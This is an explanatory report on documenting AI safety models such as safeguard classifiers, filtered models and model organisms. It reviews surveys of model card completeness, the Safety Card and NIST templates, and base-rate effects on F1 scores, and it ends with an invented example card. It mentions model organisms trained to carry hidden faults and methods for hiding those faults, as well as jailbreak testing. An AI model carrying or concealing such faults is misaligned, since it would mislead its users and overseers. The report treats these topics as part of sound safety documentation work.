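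The fall from 17.4% to 2.2% for limitations between 2022 and 2024 comes from two studies that measured different things. Liang and colleagues counted sections in cards, while Chakraborti and colleagues counted usable models, some of which have no card. Chakraborti and colleagues report that their rate is still much lower when they compare only models with cards, and they link this to their removal of placeholder text. A blank template has a heading for limitations with nothing under it, so a count based on headings can include it. Developers may also have become less careful, but these figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

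Two of the reported rates for evaluation in model cards, 15.4% and 15.9%, are close, but Mamirov and colleagues found it in over 90% of their cards. They say little about how they chose their 100 cards, and presumably picked well-documented models. They also counted a superficial mention as present.

Some automatically generated text is useful. About 85% of the environmental sections in the 2022 study came from model-building tools that record a training run's emissions and write them into the card. Software can do this for quantities it measures, but it can't measure a model's limitations.

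*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers bills of materials, which are machine-readable inventories of a model's parts that software compiles from its repository. Of the inventories for Hugging Face models, 25.4% contained training settings, 16.7% technical limitations and 9.8% an assessment of safety risks. The figure for training settings is close to the 29% implied by the 2022 study, though an inventory can also lack information that is in the repository if the software failed to recognise it.

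### Papers, base models and licences

*Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026) has the best figures on whether people can trace and cite a model. It examines whether public records would let a library identify, cite and preserve small models and derived models, such as adapters and compressed copies. In its May 2026 sample of 191,375 Hugging Face repositories, 53.5% listed an upstream model in their metadata, 46.8% had a licence tag and 33.3% referred to a scholarly paper.

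The sample includes some base models, which have no parent, so not every missing upstream model is an oversight. The paper references probably overstate how many models have their own paper, since someone who fine-tunes a model can keep the original link.

The results are worse when the search starts from papers. Lu and colleagues also collected 2,214 papers about small or derived models. Only 10.5% contained a Hugging Face link, and the researchers could match only 124 papers (5.6%) to a specific repository. In 136 papers (6.1%), they found evidence of the model's family, released files beyond code, and a direct connection between the paper and the release. Some of the 2,214 papers only evaluate or deploy an existing model, and their authors may have had no weights to publish, so 6.1% is not the success rate for papers that release a model.

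A model's family was easier to establish than its exact parent. One expert reviewed 200 of the paper records and found that 79% had enough evidence to assign the model to a family, but only 28% clearly supported one main upstream family. Similarly, writing "Llama Guard" without a version identifies the family but not the exact model.

There is no good recent figure for the share of model cards that include a citation record. Wu and colleagues checked all 66,909 cards for BibTeX entries, but they report how strongly the entries are associated with popularity, not how many cards have one. They also read 18 popular cards by hand and found a BibTeX entry in eight, an arXiv link in 16, and some account of intended use, limitations or risks in 12. Those 18 cards had a median of about 1,040 words, more than twice the median for popular models, so these shares may be too high for popular models as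 a whole.

None of the five main studies counted how many cards give a commit hash, a prompt template or a decision threshold. Their evaluation figures show that developers reported something about testing, but an outsider would need the exact setup to reproduce a score.

### Inferences about safety models

Survey results can depend heavily on which models are sampled. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026, whereas more than half of all repositories had none in 2022. The dates differ, but the 2022 study alone shows the same contrast, since 67.0% of the top 100 cards had citation sections, compared with 14.4% of all cards. A sample of popular models is better for learning what a typical download comes with, and a sample of all models is better for learning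 what a typical developer writes.

For safety models, a survey's findings would depend even more on whether it weights repositories by downloads. WildGuard, the four main versions of Llama Guard, the 18 Deep Ignorance models and the 154 repositories in AuditBench's account total 177 repositories. AuditBench accounts for 87% of them, and its cards are probably blank. A survey that counted every repository equally would suggest that hardly anyone documents safety models. A survey weighted by downloads would probably mostly reflect WildGuard and Llama Guard, which have long cards.

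The filters in general surveys can also remove safety models:

- Chakraborti and colleagues left out gated repositories with private files. WildGuard is behind an access form, and so are other models whose developers worry about misuse.
- Wu and colleagues dropped repositories smaller than 300 MiB. That can exclude small classifiers, since one with 100 million weights in total takes up only about 200 megabytes in 16-bit format.
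- Wu and colleagues also required at least two likes, which cut their sample from 967,002 models to 66,909. A model organism that a few research groups use may never get two.

The closest thing to a count of what safety model cards omit covers ordinary models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) collected 1,253 fine-tunes and adapters of Llama 3.2 1B, which is also the base model of the smallest Llama Guard 3. A keyword filter kept 521 of their cards, and a language model then judged what each one documented. It found the training method in 436 cards, the dataset in 148, and some safety-related purpose or measure in only 60. These models' developers mostly weren't doing safety work, so the count is better evidence of how rarely people consider safety when they adapt a model than of how safety researchers write cards.

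Safety researchers may well document their models better than average, since many of them publish papers and the bill-of-materials study found that models with paper and dataset information tend to have better documentation. But a card can pass a survey's checks and still have serious faults. WildGuard's card has text on evaluation and limitations, a licence, a paper link and a citation entry, so it would pass nearly every check in these studies, though it lacks the base model field. None of the checks would detect that its headline figures differ from the paper's, or that its citation omits the conference. Llama Guard 4's card would count as linked to a paper even though the paper describes an earlier generation of models. To find faults like these, a surveyor would have to open each paper and compare it with the card.

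## What a safety model release should tell its users

Surveys count the headings on model cards, but developers need to know what to write under them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper at ICML 2026, proposes a detailed form called the Safety Card. The Safety Card covers a model's origins well but is poorly suited to classifiers.

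### The Safety Card proposal

Once developers publish a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it and publish the result without the original warnings. The researchers therefore want three documents to work together. A model card informs people, an acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses, and a licence can make those limits legally binding. Of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, 85.0% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had a use policy. The paper also reports safety information for 75.2% of the models, but that figure apparently comes from a search for keywords that include everyday words such as "availability" and "capabilities".

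Use policies often conflict with licences. Apache 2.0, the most common licence in the sample, gives everyone broad rights to use and change a work, which leaves little room for a list of forbidden uses. US courts have also generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without giving users proper notice. Ai2's access form for WildGuard gives users proper notice but still conflicts with the model's Apache licence. The researchers propose a rewritten Apache licence with the use policy attached.

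They make two criticisms of the cards themselves. Warnings such as "may generate harmful content" leave out what the developers tested and how the model failed. Developers also rarely disclose which other models helped train theirs, for example by writing training examples or scoring answers, so users can't tell where the model's tendencies and mistakes come from.

| Part of the Safety Card | What developers fill in |
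|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version, size, access to tools, intended and discouraged uses |
| Upstream models | The base model and its checkpoint, and any models that supplied training examples, answers to imitate or feedback |
| Synthetic data | Which models wrote it, how the developers filtered it, and what they can't verify |
| Safety tuning | Each training stage, whether feedback came from people or AI, and how much of the AI feedback people checked |
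| Adversarial testing | Who attacked the model and with what methods |
| Observed behaviour | Responses to direct requests, rephrased requests, role play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks, and the least fine-tuning that removes the safeguards |
| Benchmark scores | Optional |
| Limits | Known failures and, separately, what nobody has tested |
| Notice to people who modify the model | The results apply only to this checkpoint, so they must test again |
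| Related documents | The use policy, licence and technical report, with a contact for safety concerns |

The part on upstream models would improve most safety releases. For example, Ai2 could use it to record that GPT-4 checked the labels in WildGuard's training data. The fine-tuning field suits Deep Ignorance, whose developers ran fine-tuning tests.

The Safety Card form doesn't fit a safeguard model well. Developers can describe their model as a base, instruction-tuned, chat or agentic model, but not as a classifier. The questions about observed behaviour are mostly about refusals, and a classifier doesn't refuse anything. Its error rates would go under benchmark scores, the only optional part. There is no field for a prompt template or a citation record. Developers who used a language model to judge their results have to name it, but they don't have to give its commit or prompt template,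 so a completed card could still fail to show how the judge worked.

### Cost, unchecked claims and empty forms

The Safety Card has more than a hundred checkboxes, plus blanks for text. The researchers acknowledge that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices are often a burden and help no one, but they argue that people who build on models are more technically capable than ordinary consumers, and that poor voluntary documentation may invite stricter laws. The point about readers is reasonable, but two students releasing a model would still have to run all the tests. A more promising suggestion, which the researchers leave for future work, is to require more documentation for more capable models. Safety releases would need an exception, since even a tiny model with a hidden fault needs a warning.

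Software can draft part of a model card. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, had a language model write cards for 48 popular models from their papers, settings files and similar material. Of these cards, 54.17% were entirely correct, and a typical faulty card had one inaccurate section. Quality depended most on whether the language model had the paper. The study only included models whose existing cards contained at least 1,000 words, so the results may be worse for a small team's classifier. The generated text differed most from the original cards in sections that need judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. Developers could have software draft the training details and then check them, but they should write the limitations themselves.

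Self-reporting is a harder problem, because developers want their models to look good. The Safety Card paper argues that selective disclosure is more difficult when the card, use policy and licence must agree. This is weak protection, since the same developer usually writes or chooses all three. The paper also suggests outside audits, checks by hosting sites and community tests, which are better. The easiest check is a command that anyone can run to reproduce the reported scores.

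A form can also be complete without being informative. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted the words in 1,576,152 Hugging Face cards. Their list of the most frequent words starts with "information" and "needed", and "optional" comes fourth. These words probably come from blank templates. Tick boxes are even less informative, because a tick beside "Resists role-play jailbreaks" could mean that the model resisted 60% of attempts or 99%. The Safety Card has blanks for the test set and success rate, but developers can leave them empty. A measured rate or the words "not tested" would be better than a tick.

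### Other templates and EU law

Hugging Face's annotated template is shorter and divides the work among three roles. A developer describes training and results, a "sociotechnic" with knowledge of law, ethics or society covers bias and risks, and a project organiser does most of the rest. One person can fill several roles.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing another template. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the first full draft, came out in July 2026. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to submit the final text to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. Any resulting standard would be voluntary.

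| Item | Safety Card | Hugging Face template | NIST draft, default version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name and version | Free text | Enough information to identify the model |
| Base model | Checkpoint | Optional | Optional |
| Citation record | No field | Optional | Recommended for models outsiders can access |
| Results | Benchmarks optional | Ideally broken down by group or task | Recommended, with breakdowns optional |
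| Change log | Only the date of the last update | No field | Optional |
| Contact | For safety concerns | For questions about the card | Recommended for models outsiders can access |

The NIST draft sensibly requires developers to fill any field they include with relevant information, so a heading followed by "More information needed" breaks the standard. But hardly any fields are compulsory. Even in the stricter default version, a card could conform with little more than identifying information, a short description, a document version number and the licence.

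The draft also covers only a model's architecture and weights. Amironesei and Dunietz leave out the filters that companies ship alongside a chatbot and the processing steps applied to a model's output. A safeguard model published on its own seems to be covered, but the rule that turns its score into a label may not be. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, had asked NIST for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

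In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the Safety Card paper, developers of these models must give documentation to companies that build on them, and can meet this duty by following a code of practice that includes a standard form. The form's topics include training data, capabilities, limitations and intended uses. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt if their developers also publish the weights and information about the architecture and usage. A model card can often supply that information. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A narrow safety classifier probably isn't a general-purpose model. Developers who add use restrictions to a licence, as the paper recommends, should check whether the licence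 still counts as free and open-source.

### What to include, and why

Every safety model release should include these items:

- Exact identity. Give the repository name, the full commit hash of the weights and the number format, and identify the base model in the same way. A card can't contain the hash of its own commit, because the hash depends on the card's text. Developers can upload the weights first, copy the hash, and add the card in a second commit. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* also advises using separate repositories for different weights, which makes it clearer which model a card describes.
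- Paper and version. Name the version that contains the reported scores, or state that there is no paper. Otherwise, readers may take a paper about an older model for the source.
- Citation record. Provide one entry for the paper and one for the model, since neither can stand in for the other. Someone should update the paper's entry after a conference accepts it.
- Training data and method. Name the datasets, their commits, the share of synthetic text and the models that wrote or labelled it. A classifier learns its labeller's mistakes.
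- Evaluation commands and expected scores. With a command, a test set and the expected output, a stranger can check the developers' claim. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* also recommends stating the metric and which part of the dataset the developers used.
- Known failures. List them separately from conditions that nobody has tested, since readers could otherwise take silence for a good result.
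- Intended and excluded uses. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024), in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, ask whether WildGuard could replace human moderators of English social media posts in South Africa. Its benchmark scores don't settle that. Users also need a stated purpose before they can report a flaw, which the post defines as unexpected behaviour outside a model's intent and scope.
- Hazards. Describe who could be hurt, and how, if the model fails or someone misuses it. The same error rate matters much more on a crisis line than in a research project.
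- Licence. Include any use policy and the base model's conditions, and make sure they agree. Users shouldn't have to decide which document wins.
- Change log. Give the date of each change, what changed, and whether the developers ran the tests again. This tells researchers whether an old score still applies.
- Contact for reporting flaws. Offer a public channel and a private one for attacks that others could copy. McGregor and colleagues point out that a model that handles 99% of toxic prompts correctly can still fail billions of times, so developers should ask for patterns of failure as well as single prompts.

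The remaining details depend on the kind of release:

| Item | Safeguard model | Filtered model | Model organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template and settings | Full wording, harm definitions, threshold, and the meaning of each label | The prompt format used in the tests | The system prompt and chat template that bring out the fault |
| Error rates | Missed harm and false alarms, by category and language | Scores on the dangerous subject and on general tests, beside those of the unfiltered model | How often the fault appears, beside the base model's rate |
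| Training details | Who labelled the data, and under what rules | What the filter removed, how much, and at which stage | The method used to train in the fault and any method used to hide it |
| Known failures | Disguised requests and unreadable output | Results after further training, and with the missing facts in the prompt | Leaked training text and damage to other abilities |
| Excluded uses | Those that the error rates can't support | Any use that relies on the model staying ignorant | Any use outside research |

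Caut and colleagues would record a prompt's exact wording, any worked examples in it, and how the developers chose those examples. For a model organism, the description of the fault can go in a separate file.

### What an F1 score hides

Suppose 10,000 people each send a chatbot one message, and 1% of the messages are harmful. A safeguard model catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

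- Of the 100 harmful messages, the model flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,900 harmless messages, it flags 495.
- It flags 585 messages in total, and only 90 of them, about 15%, are harmful.

The model's false alarm rate is low, but there are 99 times as many harmless messages as harmful ones. The general formula is:

```text
harmful share of flags = (h × c) / (h × c + (1 − h) × a)

h = share of all messages that are harmful
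c = share of harmful messages that the model catches
a = share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags
```

Developers often test classifiers on sets with a far higher share of harmful messages than real traffic contains. If half of the test messages were harmful, this model would have an F1 score of 92.3. On the traffic in the example, its F1 score would be 26.3 with the same two error rates.

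Even on the same test set, models with equal F1 scores can behave very differently in use. These three invented models would all score 92.3 on the balanced test:

| Model | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful share of flags when 1% of messages are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.6% | 1.0% | 47% |
| B | 90.0% | 5.0% | 15% |
| C | 99.0% | 15.5% | 6% |

An F1 score alone doesn't help a company choose a model. A company that blocks messages automatically would probably want model A, because model C would block over 1,500 harmless messages out of 10,000. Model C might suit a service where people review every flag and missing a threat would be terrible.

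According to Meta's card, Llama Guard 4 misses 31% of harmful responses and flags 11% of harmless ones. At those rates, if 1% of a chatbot's responses were harmful, only about 6% of the flagged responses would be harmful. That share could be higher in real traffic, because test sets often contain harmless texts that are hard to tell from harmful ones, so developers should also measure false alarms on a sample of ordinary messages.

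The false alarm rate has to be measured on a large sample of harmless messages. If a model flags none of 300 harmless messages, its true false alarm rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, if about 1% of messages are harmful and the model catches 90% of them, about half of its flags would be wrong. If a model returns a score, the card should also give the threshold, or results at several thresholds, as Hugging Face recommends, so that users can choose a balance between missed harmful messages and false alarms.

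### A complete card for an invented safeguard model

The card below is for an invented classifier, and all its figures are made up. The words in capitals are placeholders that a real developer would fill in.

````markdown
---
license: apache-2.0
language:
- en
- es
pipeline_tag: text-classification
base_model: example-lab/small-chat-1b
base_model_relation: finetune
datasets:
- example-lab/harmful-prompts
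---

# Prompt Filter v2

Labels one user message as harmful (1) or harmless (0).
Covers violence, self-harm and fraud in English and Spanish.

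## Identity

Weights: 16-bit, uploaded 2 March 2026, commit
5d1e7a90c3b24f68a1d07e9b3c52f8446ab0e913
Later commits change only this card.

Base model: example-lab/small-chat-1b, 16-bit, commit
9b04c6e271fa4d358e60b2c9d7135fa024ce8b61

Paper: "Filtering Prompts in Two Languages",
preprint version 2, ARXIV-LINK

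## How to run it

Put the message into this text and change nothing else:

    Harmful means threatening violence, encouraging
    self-harm, or deceiving people for money.
    Is this message harmful? {message}

The model returns a score from 0 to 1.
A score of 0.50 or more means harmful.
There is no random sampling.

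## Training

40,000 messages from the "train" part of
example-lab/harmful-prompts, commit
c27f5a180e9d43b6f18a7c025be6d934a0817fc5
example-lab/large-chat-70b wrote 60% of them.
Three people labelled each message, and the majority decided.
Settings: train.yaml

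## Results

The "test" part has 200 harmful messages for each category
in each language, and 10,000 ordinary harmless messages
for each language.

|                           | English | Spanish |
|---------------------------|---------|---------|
| Missed: violence          | 4%      | 7%      |
| Missed: self-harm         | 12%     | 21%     |
| Missed: fraud             | 8%      | 13%     |
| Harmless messages flagged | 1%      | 2%      |

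If 1% of messages are harmful, about 48% of flagged English
messages and 30% of flagged Spanish ones will be harmful.

To check, run `python evaluate.py`, which loads the commit above.
Expected output: missed 130 of 1200, flagged 300 of 20000

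## Limits

Missed 35 of 100 English requests disguised as fiction.
Not tested: other languages, chatbot responses, and
harm spread over several messages.

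## Uses and hazards

The release of a model that flags messages should tell users that the model is meant for choosing messages for human review, and that it should not be used to ban people or as the only check for self-harm. It should also tell them that a missed message can delay help and a false alarm can expose a private message to a reviewer.

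## Licence

Apache 2.0. The advice on uses is not a licence condition.

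## Changes

9 June 2026: card only. Added the test on disguised requests.
2 March 2026: first release of v2. Added Spanish.

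## Report a flaw

A safety model release should ask users to report failures on the repository's discussion page, giving the kind of message, an example and how often the model fails. For attacks that others could copy, it should direct users to the private address in SECURITY.md.

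## Citation

Cite the paper for the method and the model for the weights.

```bibtex
@misc{doe2026filtering,
  author        = {Doe, Jane and Roe, Richard},
  title         = {Filtering Prompts in Two Languages},
  year          = {2026},
  eprint        = {ARXIV-NUMBER},
  archivePrefix = {arXiv},
  note          = {arXiv preprint, version 2}
}

@misc{doe2026promptfilter,
  author       = {Doe, Jane and Roe, Richard and Poe, Ana},
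  title        = {{Prompt Filter v2}},
  year         = {2026},
  howpublished = {Hugging Face repository
                  example-lab/prompt-filter-v2},
  note         = {Model weights. Commit
                  5d1e7a90c3b24f68a1d07e9b3c52f8446ab0e913}
}
```
````

Ana Poe appears only in the model's citation entry, so citing only the paper would leave her out. She might have prepared the data or run the training without writing the paper. The expected output is a count of errors, so a checker can compare it with their own result without asking how the developers averaged the scores.

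The model's worst result on the card is that it misses 21% of Spanish self-harm messages. An overall average would hide this, since the model misses about 11% of harmful messages across both languages.

### One long card, or a short card and a paper

Amironesei and Dunietz note that longer documentation contains more of what people need but can overwhelm readers, take more staff time and be harder to keep current. They suggest separate versions for different audiences, or a clear structure that lets readers skip parts. Hugging Face's release checklist calls for a concise release, but its *Building a model card* guide recommends filling in as many sections as possible.

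A short card that links to the paper takes less work than a long one and leaves fewer numbers to keep consistent. WildGuard's card and paper give different headline figures, which might not have happened if Ai2 had put the results in only one place. The link also helps if someone later uses a language model to write a longer card, because Toma and colleagues found that the paper is the most useful source for this.

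A paper describes the model as it was when the paper was written, and developers may replace the weights later. Someone who finds a model through a search may never open the paper. A warning in a paper would probably not have stopped Featherless from offering a model with a hidden fault for general use. Some models, such as Llama Guard 4, have no paper.

A card of one or two pages, about the length of the example, is best for most safety releases, with the paper and separate files for the rest. The card should contain anything a user needs to run the model correctly, decide against using it, or check its main scores. The prompt template and error rates belong there even if they are also in the paper. Training settings, long result tables and long category definitions can go in files in the same repository, where the commit hash covers them too. The reasoning behind the method and the comparisons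 with other models can stay in the paper. Developers without a paper need to add to the card a short account of how they built and tested the model.
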